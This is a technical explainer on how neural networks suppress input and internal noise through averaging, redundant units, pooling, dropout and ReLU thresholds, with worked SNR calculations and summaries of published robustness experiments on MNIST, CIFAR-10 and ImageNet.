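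Averaging over examples happens during training and removes noise from the weights. If each training image has independent noise of variance σ² per pixel, the average of n images has noise of variance σ²/n, so the network ends up with a nearly clean template. Averaging over pixels happens each time the network processes an image, and it removes noise from that image. For a template w equal to the difference between two class averages, the responses to those averages differ by ‖w‖² and the noise in the response has variance σ²‖w‖², which gives an SNR of ‖w‖²/σ². More training images make the template cleaner but cannot raise this ratio above the value for a perfect template. High accuracy on clean test images is evidence only of averaging over examples, because those images contain no noise to remove.

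In an MNIST experiment, Tahmassebpur and colleagues also corrupted the test images. At each level of test corruption, training with about the same level of corruption worked best. If noisy training only gave the network a slightly worse template, clean training would have been best at every level. The result fits the penalty σ²‖w‖² derived above, which favours weights that spread the evidence over many pixels, more strongly as the training noise increases.

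## Redundant units and shared noise

A network can average over units as well as over pixels. If a hundred units in one layer respond to the same edge, the next layer can add up their outputs. How much noise this removes depends on how strongly the units' errors are correlated.

### Redundancy and averaging

A group of units is redundant when several of them carry the same information. Averaging is what the next layer does with those units, and it requires some redundancy because a sum only strengthens a signal that its inputs share. But units can be redundant without protecting the output from noise.

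Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) construct such a case in *Frivolous Units*. They call a unit redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer. They replace a unit that has activity u and outgoing weight θ with two exact copies that have outgoing weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b). Together the copies contribute θu to the next layer for any b, so the network's function is unchanged. But if b is large, removing one copy changes the output greatly.

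The same construction can increase noise. If each copy has independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the sum has variance ½(θ² + b²)σ², compared with θ²σ² for the single unit. Equal weights (b = 0) halve the variance. Setting b = θ leaves it unchanged, because the second copy then has a weight of zero, and b = 3θ makes it five times as large. The copies reduce noise only when both weights have the same sign.

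### The noise in a mean of n units

Suppose n units each output the same signal plus noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two of them has correlation r. The variance of their mean is the sum of all n² covariances, divided by n². Of these covariances, n are the units' own variances, σ², and the other n(n − 1) are rσ². This gives

variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

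The table gives this variance as a percentage of σ².

| Units | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 100% |

Averaging 100 units with independent noise raises the SNR by a factor of 100. If the noise in each pair of units has a correlation of r = 0.5, the SNR only about doubles, and averaging 10 units would do almost as well. For any positive r, the gain cannot exceed 1/r, however many units there are.

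The formula is easier to interpret if we split each unit's noise into a *shared* part of variance rσ², which is the same in all units, and a *private* part of variance (1 − r)σ², which is independent in each. Averaging shrinks only the private part. If the next layer uses weights wᵢ instead of a plain mean, the output noise is

rσ²(Σwᵢ)² + (1 − r)σ²Σwᵢ².

Spreading a fixed total weight over more units reduces the second term but not the first. Weights that sum to zero remove the first term, just as the kernel (−1, 0, 1) cancels a flicker common to all its pixels, but they also cancel any signal that is equal in all the units.

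### Copies of a unit and noise in the image

An exact copy of a unit has the same weights and bias and reads the same pixels, so its output equals the original's for every noisy image, before and after the ReLU, and r = 1. Averaging a hundred exact copies therefore removes no input noise. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (Semenova and Brunner, 2022) makes a similar point about networks with a single input unit. That unit's noise reaches every later layer, so averaging in those layers cannot suppress it.

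Redundancy helps with input noise only if the units take input from different pixels. For independent pixel noise, the correlation between the noise in two linear units' outputs is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, so it depends on how much their kernels overlap. Two 3 by 3 boxes placed one pixel apart share six of their nine pixels, which gives a correlation of 2/3, and averaging them reduces the noise power by only a sixth. Two boxes placed three pixels apart share none, and averaging them halves the noise power.

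The number of pixels limits how much averaging across units can reduce noise. Suppose 90 units read a flat patch of nine pixels, with ten units each passing on the same pixel. Each unit's noise is perfectly correlated with that of nine of the other 89 units and independent of the rest, so the average correlation is 9/89. The formula also holds for an average correlation, and here it gives the mean of the 90 units a variance of exactly σ²/9. A single unit that averages the nine pixels with a box kernel has the same variance.

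Deeper in a network, units can provide redundant evidence about an object's class while responding to different features. For example, a wheel detector and a windscreen detector both provide evidence of a car, but they take input from mostly different parts of the image. Static disturbs them almost independently, so adding their evidence reduces the effect of input noise, just as averaging over pixels does within a single unit.

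### Noise that arises inside the network

Copies are much more useful when each unit produces its own noise, as in networks built from analogue electronic or optical parts. Semenova and Brunner simulated such networks, replacing each unit with a pool of m units that received the same input and passing on the pool's average. This reduced the variance of the private noise by a factor of m, as the formula predicts for r = 0, but shared noise, such as the effect of an unsteady power supply, remained.

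To remove the shared noise, they added a *ghost neuron* to a layer. This unit receives no input but has the same shared noise as the others, and the next layer subtracts its output. They tested both methods on a network with 100 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. Noise in the units, with the shared part ten times as strong as the private part, lowered the network's accuracy from 97.54% to 92.97%. Pools of four units and a ghost neuron in the last layer raised the highest ratio of mean output to standard deviation from 25 to 100, but accuracy rose only to 93.1%. Accuracy recovered to 97.49% when they put ghost neurons in every layer and set each ghost weight to minus the sum of the other weights into the same unit. This makes the total weight on the shared noise zero, so the recovery suggests that shared noise had caused most of the errors.

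*Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification* (2024) reports the same dependence on the ghost weights, which didn't help without tuning. With the right correction, accuracy stayed at its noise-free level for any strength of shared additive noise. Neither result carries over to noisy images, because a ghost neuron receives no input, so its output contains no information about the noise in the pixels.

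Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, examined pooling, which most convolutional networks include. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, added noise to the outputs of the 3,380 convolutional units, and ran each of 10,000 test images 100 times. Taking the mean of each 2 by 2 block greatly reduced private noise, whether its strength was fixed or proportional to the unit's output. Taking the maximum also reduced noise of fixed strength, but did much worse on proportional noise because it raises the network's outputs, and the noise rises with them. However, the network with mean pooling classified 92.66% of clean digits correctly, compared with 96.65% for the network with max pooling.

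Kolesnikov and Semenova compare mean pooling to averaging duplicate neurons. The comparison is exact for private noise, and pooling a block of four units cuts its variance to 25%. But noise in the image is correlated between neighbouring units because their input patches overlap. With a 3 by 3 box kernel, the average correlation between units in a block is 0.59, so pooling cuts the variance only to 69%.

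The networks with pooling passed on less shared noise, but the researchers could predict the amount from the output weights alone, so the improvement came from the weights that training happened to find rather than from pooling itself. Two networks without pooling show how much these weights can vary. Both classified about 92% of test digits correctly and had similar values of Σwᵢ², which determines how much private noise gets through. But for one of the ten outputs, (Σwᵢ)², which determines how much shared noise gets through, was 434,192 in the first network and 791 in the second. Training without shared noise does nothing to keep this value small.

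### What training rewards

*Dropout* is a training method that sets each unit's output to zero with probability p at each step. The usual version also multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same, so every output is multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p).

Suppose n units hold the same value a, and the next layer reads them with weights that add up to 1. Dropout then adds noise to the sum with variance

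a² × p/(1 − p) × Σwᵢ².

With squared error, this variance adds to the training loss, just as pixel noise does. It is lowest when all the weights equal 1/n, so that Σwᵢ² is also 1/n. At p = 0.5, a single unit gives a variance of a², and ten equally weighted copies give a²/10. Training can therefore lower the loss by developing more copies and weighting them equally.

Private additive noise of variance τ² contributes τ²Σwᵢ², so it favors copies too. But the network can also reduce this term by making the units' activities larger and the weights that read them smaller. This doesn't work with dropout, because dropout noise grows with the activity.

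Now suppose the noise is in the pixels and the n copies all have kernel k. The noise variance of their weighted sum is σ²‖k‖²(Σwᵢ)². Since the weights sum to 1, this equals σ²‖k‖² regardless of the number of copies or how the weights are divided among them. Duplicating a unit therefore doesn't reduce input noise. Better kernels and units that read different pixels can reduce it, so a network trained only on noisy images need not develop duplicates.

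Experiments agree with the part of this argument about dropout. In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) found that in networks trained with dropout, the input weights of hidden units tend to gather along a few directions. ReLU units whose weights and biases point in the same direction give the same response up to scale, so a network with many near-copies of its units would show this pattern. Zhang and Xu interpret it as a sign that dropout makes the network simpler.

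*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) describes the benefit of redundancy over many layers. Let C be the information a layer can carry without noise, and let each of N layers lose a fraction D of its units. If the units carry no redundant information, each layer loses a further fraction D of what remains, which leaves C(1 − D)^N. A redundant code spreads each piece of information over many units, so every layer can restore what the previous one lost, and about C(1 − D) can pass through the whole network. With five layers and 20% dropout, the code without redundancy preserves 33% of C, and the redundant code preserves about 80%.

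To look for such codes, Marshall and Kirchner trained image autoencoders with different amounts of dropout and measured the variance of each layer's activations along their principal directions. In a redundant layer, these variances fall off quickly from the largest to the smallest, because the units vary together in only a few patterns. With more dropout, the variances generally fell off faster, and in later layers their curve began to resemble the sharp step expected of a linear error-correcting code. However, Marshall and Kirchner do not identify the code, and a layer that encoded few things about the image would also have few directions with large variance.

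Training with internal noise also makes networks resistant to it. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025) trained small digit classifiers with noise in their 20 hidden units. Networks trained with moderate private noise had nearly the same accuracy in noise-free tests as those trained without noise, close to 90%, and were more accurate in noisy tests. Networks trained with shared additive noise became almost immune to it, even when it was stronger than in training.

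The network could have that immunity without redundancy if the weights into each of the ten outputs have the same sum. Shared noise of size ξ shifts each output by ξ times the sum of its weights, so equal sums would shift every output by the same amount and the largest would stay the largest. This explanation is untested, because the study did not measure the weights or the redundancy of the hidden units.

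### Removing weights from AlexNet

In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) damaged a trained AlexNet one layer at a time and tested it on ImageNet photographs. They measured how often the true label was among the network's five highest outputs, which was 79.1% of the time for the intact network. The table shows the number of weights in each of a layer's kernels and the effect of setting a random half of that layer's weights to zero.

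| Layer | Weights per kernel | Accuracy with half removed |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 363 | 26.9% |
| Second | 1,200 | 60.7% |
| Third to fifth | 1,728 to 2,304 | at least 70.8% |

AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, which were trained with dropout, were even more robust. Removing up to 80% of their weights lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

Cheney and colleagues suggest that units in later layers receive redundant information from many earlier features, while the first layer receives only pixels. The number of weights probably also matters. When a unit adds up many inputs that push its total in the same direction, random losses change the total by a smaller proportion, for the same reason that averaging reduces noise. The first layer has the fewest inputs per unit, and many of its kernels detect edges with positive and negative weights that cancel on a flat patch. Removing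 half of those weights at random upsets that balance. Depth alone does not explain the pattern, because although damage to the first layer passes through all the others, accuracy depended little on which of the last three convolutional layers was damaged.

In almost every comparison, removing whole kernels reduced accuracy more than removing the same proportion of weights at random. In the second to fifth convolutional layers, accuracy fell nearly linearly as the proportion of removed kernels increased. If most kernels had several copies, removing the first few should have reduced accuracy very little. The results fit a network in which each unit combines many partly redundant inputs, but few units are duplicates of each other.

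The contrast between early and late layers also has exceptions. Cheney and colleagues added random numbers to the weights of VGG-16, with the same standard deviation as the weights. Later layers were again more robust, but perturbing the second layer reduced the network's accuracy by only 3.56%. None of these experiments used noisy images, so they measure how well the network tolerates damage to itself rather than noise in its input.

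### Interchangeable groups in wide networks

There is better evidence of duplication in very wide networks, but between groups of units rather than single units. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the units in a network's last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and measured accuracy without retraining. Above a critical subset size, the error approached that of a large ensemble of networks. The gap shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of units kept, just as the standard deviation of an average of w independent measurements does.

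Subsets above the critical size, which Doimo and colleagues call *clones*, had three properties:

- They classified nearly all the training images correctly.
- A linear map from their activities could reconstruct the activities of the whole layer almost perfectly.
- The small errors left over from this reconstruction were nearly uncorrelated between units.

The critical size was about 100 units for a CIFAR-10 network with 512 units in its last layer, so the layer could hold about five clones.

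The leftover errors that the paper calls noise vary from one image to another. A unit may respond slightly too strongly to one photograph of a cat and slightly too weakly to another. The errors do not vary between presentations of the same image, because these networks are deterministic. These errors must come from the weights. Random starting weights and the random order of training examples could both produce them. The paper mentions these causes for networks trained separately, but it does not test where the errors within a single network come from.

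Averaging over clones therefore removes errors that training left in individual units. It may not remove pixel noise, because the clones take input from the same earlier layers and the noise could disturb them together. Testing this would require showing the network one image with many different samples of noise and measuring the correlation r between clones.

The clones appeared without dropout, but only in networks trained with weight decay until they made almost no errors on the training set. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had no clones, even with 8,192 units in its last layer. At that width, it still misclassified about 8% of the training images. When the rest of a network was too narrow to fit the training set, widening the last layer did not lower the test error.

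Weight decay does not obviously favor duplicate units. In a two-layer ReLU network, splitting a unit into n copies and dividing each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by √n changes neither the function nor the sum of squared weights. Weight decay might instead help by shrinking the parts of the weights that make units differ for no useful reason, but the experiments do not establish this.

### Redundancy as a by-product of width

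A network may contain redundant units because it has more units than it needs. Casper and colleagues trained several kinds of network at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size and counted the units they could reconstruct from the others, leaving at most 5% of the variance unexplained. In all but one kind of network, doubling the width more than doubled the number of redundant units.

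This happened even when the researchers gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, so that the networks could only memorise them, and in small networks trained on uncorrelated random inputs. Redundancy therefore does not require noise in training, useful features or structure in the data. Dropout and weight decay changed the trend only modestly, while the size of the random starting weights had a larger effect. This is compatible with the need for weight decay in Doimo and colleagues' experiments, because a unit can be easy to reconstruct without its remaining error being independent of the other units' errors.

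The objection weakens any argument that rests only on finding redundant units in a noise-trained network. The network would also have to show more redundancy than a clean-trained one of the same width and with similar starting weights. But copies that are a by-product of excess width still reduce private noise as well as copies that training favoured, provided that the next layer weights them similarly. For noise in the image, the correlation between the copies' errors matters more than their origin. If that correlation is r = 0.9, a wide layer can improve the SNR by at most 11%, however many copies it contains.

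## Thresholds and gates

Averaging reduces noise by the same factor in every image, whether or not the image contains the feature that a unit detects. A threshold instead keeps the unit at zero when the feature is absent and lets it respond when the feature is strong. The threshold also works on a single unit, so it doesn't need several inputs with independent noise.

### What a negative bias blocks

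A ReLU unit with a bias of −t outputs max(0, z − t), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the feature is absent, so that z contains only Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. (For independent pixel noise of standard deviation σ and a kernel k, s equals σ‖k‖.) The noise leaks through whenever z exceeds t, which happens with probability

1 − Φ(t/s).

This is 50% for a bias of zero, 2.3% for a threshold of two standard deviations and 0.13% for a threshold of three.

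The threshold also removes some signal. A feature that raises z by less than t gets through only when noise pushes z above t, and a stronger feature is reduced by t. The noise on top of a strong feature passes in full, like the error at the edge in the row of six pixels.

The table shows both effects for a feature that raises z by 5s and appears in one patch in 20. The leaked power is the mean square of the output in patches without the feature, as a percentage of s². The last column gives the SNR of the unit's output, calculated with the earlier formula.

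| Threshold | Noise values that leak | Leaked power | Height of the feature | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5s | 2.7 |
| s | 16% | 7.5% | 4s | 6.3 |
| 2s | 2.3% | 0.58% | 3s | 7.7 |
| 3s | 0.13% | 0.02% | 2s | 4.0 |

Without the ReLU, the SNR would be 1.2. Raising the threshold helps at first, because 19 of the 20 patches contain only noise. Above about 2s, little noise from those patches still gets through, and raising the threshold further mainly cuts the signal.

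The benefit depends on the feature being rare. If it appeared in half of the patches, a linear unit would have an SNR of 6.3, and a threshold of 2s would lower the SNR to 4.5.

### The soft threshold and sparse signals

A single ReLU discards every negative value. Two of them can form a filter that keeps strong values of both signs:

S(z) = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(−z − t).

This is the *soft threshold*. With t = 2, it turns 5 into 3 and −5 into −3, and it sets everything between −2 and 2 to zero. Noise can leak through on either side, so the leak rates double, to 4.6% with a threshold of two standard deviations and 0.27% with a threshold of three.

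The soft threshold suits *sparse* signals, which are zero most of the time and occasionally large. For example, suppose a signal is +5s or −5s in one image out of 20 and zero in the rest. Its mean square is 1.25s², so the Wiener filter multiplies every image's value by 1.25/2.25, or 0.56, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.56s². A soft threshold of 2s leaves only 0.26s², because its squared error is about 5s² when the signal is present but almost zero in the other 19 images. If the signal followed a bell curve instead, no filter could have a lower mean squared error than the Wiener filter.

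Edge detectors produce sparse outputs from photographs, even though the pixel values are not sparse. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, give the example of Gabor filters, striped kernels that respond to edges of one orientation. On natural images, many of their outputs are near zero and a few are very large, so a threshold can separate the large values from noise. A kernel can therefore help a threshold both by averaging out some of the noise and by making the signal sparse.

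In 1994 the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed a threshold that depends only on the noise level σ and the number of values n:

t = σ√(2 ln n).

The largest magnitude among n independent Gaussian noise values with standard deviation σ rarely exceeds σ√(2 ln n). For 1,024 values, this threshold is 3.7σ, and on average only 0.2 of the noise values exceed it in magnitude, compared with 47 at a threshold of 2σ. It removes nearly all false responses, but also more real features than a lower threshold would.

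### Three thresholded copies of a digit

The main example of a threshold filter read from a network's weights comes from adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits, with 32 kernels in its first layer and 64 in its second. Training perturbed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network then classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study. After ordinary training, the same architecture reached 99.2% on clean digits but 6.4% under a simple one-step attack.

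The researchers then compared the weights of a normally trained network with those of two adversarially trained ones, which differed only in their random starting weights. Both adversarially trained networks used just 3 of their 32 first-layer kernels, and each of these three kernels had a single non-zero weight. Such a kernel only rescales the image. Together with its bias and ReLU, it computes

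ReLU(αx − β)

for each pixel value x, with constants α and β. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the image, thresholded at different values.

A pixel below β/α gives an output of zero. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most δ, any pixel below β/α − δ still gives zero after the attack. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so this protects most of the image.

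The same channel would block random noise on the background. With a threshold of 0.3 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, noise would pass through at about one of the 784 pixels in an all-black image, on average. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it would pass through at about 124.

Adversarial training also changed the later layers. The second layer's kernels were fairly sparse and had a much wider range of values than those of the normally trained network, and only their connections to the three live channels mattered. The output layer's weights were similar in all three networks, but its biases differed. In the two adversarially trained networks, the biases of the ten classes were far from equal and followed nearly the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack, so the network learns to predict those digits less readily.

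The researchers also built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple attack fooled those networks on every test image. The features were therefore not enough to make a network robust, at least in the form they inserted. They do not report the opposite test of removing the thresholds from a robust network and measuring how much robustness it loses.

### Thresholds built in before training

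A later experiment worked better because it fixed the thresholds and trained the rest of the network around them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, first worked out why MNIST might favour thresholds. In their model, every pixel is +1 or −1. Each class has a template, and each pixel of an image matches its class's template with probability ½ + τ, where τ is small.

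A linear classifier that uses the template as its weights gets evidence of 2τ from each pixel on average. An attacker who can change every pixel by δ can subtract δ from each contribution, so the classifier fails once δ is larger than about 2τ. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can do well when δ is above 3τ. But setting every positive pixel to +1 and every negative one to −1 before classification undoes any change smaller than 1. With this step, and a τ that is not too small, even a classifier built from a single training image has an error of at most 1%.

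The calculation also shows why adversarial training might produce single-pixel kernels. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most δ can shift a weighted sum by up to δΣ|kᵢ|. For a 3 by 3 box with weights of 1/9, the maximum shift is δ, the same as for a single pixel with weight 1. The box reduces independent random noise but gives no protection against this attacker. Averaging therefore helps a network trained on random noise but not this adversarially trained one, so their first layers may look quite different.

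In the experiment, the researchers replaced the first convolutional layer with two fixed channels, ReLU(x − δ) and ReLU(x − (1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1, the first minus the second is 0 for any pixel below 0.1 and 0.8 for any pixel above 0.9. The next layer can therefore subtract the two channels to remove the perturbation from both black and white pixels. Either channel alone would let it through on white pixels.

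On MNIST, networks with this layer needed far fewer training images to become robust. Even with ordinary training, they came close to the best published robustness against changes of 0.1 per pixel. The original architecture could have learned the same two channels, so the fixed layer only removed the need to learn them.

This result need not contradict the failed attempt by Mądry and colleagues. They built their networks to withstand changes of 0.3 rather than 0.1, and they give few details of how they inserted the features.

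On CIFAR-10, the threshold layer made no significant difference. This fits the theory, since the pixel values in a photograph cover the whole range and leave no gap for a threshold. A perturbation of 0.1 can turn one plausible pixel value into another. A threshold on raw pixels is therefore a solution specific to nearly black-and-white images, although this result provides little evidence about thresholds in deeper layers, where the signal may be sparse.

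### Thresholds that hide gradients

A threshold can also make a network look more robust than it is, a problem called *gradient masking*. Below the threshold, the derivative of a ReLU is zero, so it doesn't show an attack that follows derivatives how to change a dark pixel. But a large change to that pixel could still switch the unit on.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found evidence of it on MNIST. They trained a network of the same design against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and many of its first-layer kernels again had a single non-zero weight. Networks trained with a limit on the perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) or on the sum of its absolute pixel changes did not develop such kernels.

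The table gives accuracy on perturbations of length up to 2. The boundary attack uses only the network's answers, without derivatives.

| Network trained against | Attack using derivatives | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 68.8% | 18.2% |
| Perturbations of length up to 2 | 69.2% | 81.4% |

The network with threshold kernels appears as robust as the other one against attacks that rely on derivatives, but less robust against attacks that don't. Among further networks, Maini and colleagues found that those with fewer threshold kernels tended to resist the second kind of attack better. They did not vary the kernels alone, so this is only a correlation. A small Jacobian has the same weakness as evidence that a network filters out noise, because strong noise can still cross the threshold.

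The results also include two kinds of random noise. Under Gaussian noise, the network with threshold kernels classified 98.9% of digits correctly, but the networks trained against the two other limits did about as well, at 98.6% and 98.9%. The noise was also weak, since a length of 2 spread over 784 pixels is only about 0.07 per pixel.

Under salt-and-pepper noise, the network with threshold kernels was 62.1% accurate, compared with 96.4% and 97.7% for the other two. Each test allowed ten restarts, so it was harsher than adding noise once. A simple explanation is that a black pixel that turns white is above any useful threshold, and a kernel that reads only one pixel cannot use the neighbouring pixels to correct the error, whereas averaging would at least dilute it.

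### Single-position kernels in larger networks

Kernels of this kind also appear in much larger networks, although their function there is less certain. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compares more than 600 million 3 by 3 kernels from two groups of networks. The first group consists of 71 publicly available networks trained to resist adversarial changes that are limited in size at each pixel. These networks cover 13 architectures and were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) or ImageNet. The second group consists of the same architectures trained without any robustness method. Gavrikov and Keuper trained this group themselves, except for ImageNet, where they used existing networks.

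The kernels of the normal and robust networks differed most in the first layer and the deepest layers. The first layers of the normal networks contained varied patterns, while in almost all the robust networks, many first-layer kernels had weights at only one position and computed a weighted sum of that pixel's red, green and blue values. The first-layer finding covers only the CIFAR networks, because the ImageNet networks had larger first-layer kernels, which the study left out.

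Gavrikov and Keuper hypothesise that these kernels act as thresholds when a ReLU follows them. To support this, they show one robust network's first-layer activations for a picture of a cat, with and without an adversarial perturbation. For several of the kernels, the difference between the two activations is blank over whole regions, such as the cat or the background. A threshold would produce this, because a unit that stays at zero for both images shows no difference.

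The evidence is visual and comes from a few kernels and one picture. The large comparison covers kernel weights, and a kernel without its bias doesn't show where the unit switches off. A blank region also doesn't prove that the filter is useful, because the channel may have lost the signal there along with the perturbation. A stronger test would set the thresholds to zero and check whether the perturbation returns and accuracy falls.

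The result also seems to conflict with Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, in which a threshold layer did not help on CIFAR-10. One possible explanation is that learned kernels can combine colours in many ways, so each blocks perturbations in a different part of the picture, while the fixed layer applied the same two thresholds to every image. Another is that the single-position kernels arise for a different reason, such as that averaging does not hinder the attacker, and the thresholds contribute little.

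### How noisy training favours thresholds

All of these weight readings come from networks trained on adversarial perturbations. For random noise, a derivation predicts negative biases, and experiments largely confirm this prediction.

Bricken and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder with one hidden layer of ReLU units on images with Gaussian noise. Let rᵢ be the error that output i would have without noise, and let ηⱼ be the change that the noise causes in hidden unit j after the ReLU. The weight from unit j to output i is Wᵢⱼ. Averaged over the noise, the squared error of output i is

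rᵢ² − 2rᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Mean[ηⱼ] + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² Mean[ηⱼ²] + Σⱼ≠ₖ WᵢⱼWᵢₖ Mean[ηⱼηₖ].

The term rᵢ² is the ordinary error. Each of the other three favours a property of the hidden units:

- *Margin.* Mean[ηⱼ] is positive because the ReLU cuts off negative values but keeps positive ones. If z is the unit's clean input, including the bias, and s is its noise, this shift is 0.4s when z is at zero and only 0.008s when z is 2s away on either side. Units should therefore stay away from the point where they switch.
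- *Sparsity.* Mean[ηⱼ²] is 0.96s² for a unit that is on by 2s, but 0.006s² for one that is off by 2s. A unit should therefore be off unless the output needs it.
- *Specialisation.* Mean[ηⱼηₖ] measures noise that two units share. It is small if either unit is safely off, or if the two read different parts of the image.

The margin term is less clear than the other two, because rᵢ can be positive or negative, and a shift can sometimes reduce the error. But all three terms become small when a unit is far below zero. Enlarging the unit's input weights cannot put it there, because this increases s by the same factor. A negative bias can, and a specialised kernel can still lift the unit well above zero when its feature appears.

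Strong noise has an effect that Bishop's penalty on the Jacobian, which holds for weak noise, does not capture. Bricken and colleagues report that training with that penalty alone does not produce sparse activity. The derivative of a ReLU depends only on whether the unit is on or off, so the penalty does not fall when an inactive unit's pre-activation moves further below zero. Strong noise sometimes switches the unit on, so training with it can push the pre-activation further down.

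In experiments with 10,000 hidden units, stronger training noise led to more negative biases and fewer active units. When another network first reduced each CIFAR-10 image to 256 numbers, the units' biases all moved towards the same negative value, and their weight vectors towards the same length. Forcing all units to share one bias barely changed accuracy or sparsity. When the inputs were raw pixels, many units developed Gabor filters or kernels whose centre and surround had opposite signs.

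The researchers also measured Mean[ηⱼηₖ] directly by adding 100 noise patterns to each of five images, and found that it was lower in networks trained with more noise. But this measure is absolute, and those networks also had smaller weights, so part of the drop could come from smaller activations rather than a better SNR.

The effect was weaker for classification. On the image summaries, a classifier trained without noise had 66% of its units active. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduced this to 55%, and noise of 0.3 reduced it to 45%. After the researchers removed the noise, both noise-trained classifiers reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for the classifier trained without noise. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a classifier can tolerate more overlap between its units because it only has to separate ten classes.

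The least encouraging result came from the convolutional network, AlexNet, which was trained on CIFAR-10 with noise in the pixels that was then gradually removed. Its accuracy on new images was about 62%, compared with 82% for a network trained without noise. Many of its units were also dead, meaning they output zero for every image. Dead units make activity look sparse but filter nothing. Reducing their number did not restore the accuracy.

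Bricken and colleagues suspect that convolution is incompatible with noisy training, but other convolutional networks trained with noise do well, such as VGG-19 in the study by Jang and colleagues. The noise, with a standard deviation of at least 1.5, may have been too strong, since even at 0.8 the autoencoders could reproduce only the general appearance of an image. This experiment therefore does not show that convolutional networks use thresholds, although the derivation shows that noise favours them in a single hidden layer.

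### Thresholds and the learning rate

Even when a threshold would lower the error, training may not find it. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied a task that clearly calls for one. Each input has d numbers. One of them, at a random position, is +λ or −λ, and the rest are zero. Gaussian noise of variance 1 then covers all of them, and the network has to name the sign. The simplest network in the study is

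f(x) = a⁺ Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σᵢ ReLU(−xᵢ + b).

With a⁺ = 1, a⁻ = −1 and a negative b, the network applies a soft threshold to every number and adds up the results. The main experiment used d = 200 and λ = 3. With b = 0, the network adds the 200 numbers unchanged. The squared signal is then 9 and the noise variance is 200, so the SNR is 0.045. A threshold of 2 raises the SNR to about 0.39.

Whether training finds the threshold depends on the *learning rate* η, the factor that sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The derivation goes as follows:

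1. Let g(b) be the average output of ReLU(z + b) when z is noise alone. Over all 2d units, leaked noise adds Ag(b) to the output on average, where A = d(a⁺ + a⁻). This pushes every answer towards the same sign.
2. Training can remove the push by bringing A to zero, so that the leaks on the two sides cancel on average, or by lowering b, so that less noise leaks. Cancelling does nothing about the random variation in the leaks.
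3. With a small learning rate, A reaches zero quickly, and b moves only by an amount proportional to 1/d². The network does not learn a threshold.
4. Near zero, each step multiplies A by about 1 − ½ηd²g(b)². If ½ηd²g(b)² is greater than 2, A overshoots zero by more than its previous distance and starts to swing back and forth.
5. Every swing lowers b, whichever side A is on. This continues until g(b) is small enough for A to settle.

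At the start, b is zero and g(0)² is 1/(2π), so the swings begin when η exceeds 8π/d². For d = 200, the threshold is about 0.0006, and in the experiments the bias behaved differently below and above it. At learning rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025, the bias hardly moved. At 0.0025, it fell noticeably, while the training error went up and down instead of falling steadily. Accuracy on new examples also increased with the learning rate.

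The theory shows that the bias becomes negative, but not that it becomes a good threshold. At a learning rate of 0.0025, the condition in step 5 only requires b to fall to about −0.5, half a standard deviation of the noise, where 31% of noise values still leak through. The actual bias can fall further, but the derivation gives no reason to expect it to stop at the best value.

Ahn and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two less artificial cases. One was a network that also had to learn the directions of the signals, and the other was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. In both, biases fell at larger learning rates. Ahn and colleagues do not mention adding noise to the photographs, so although a negative bias is a useful sign of a threshold, it probably does not prove that a network was trained on noisy data. Thresholds can have other uses,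 such as blocking interference between features in superposition.

An exception in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues also fits this account. When they trained their autoencoder with plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and many images per step, about half its units stayed active on the image summaries, and its biases did not change. The two networks differ, so the cause may not be the same, but in both cases small, smooth steps left the biases near zero.

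### Gates controlled by other units

A bias stays the same for every image, so a threshold that suits one noise level may fail at another. If t is three standard deviations of the noise and the noise then doubles, the leak rate rises from 0.13% to 6.7%. A gate controlled by other units can avoid this because their activity changes with the image.

Bricken and colleagues compare their shared bias to an inhibitory interneuron, a brain cell that suppresses all but the most active of its neighbours. The comparison is only partly accurate, because the interneuron responds to the current input, while the shared bias is constant after training. The bias so keeps about the same number of units active only if the inputs have similar strength.

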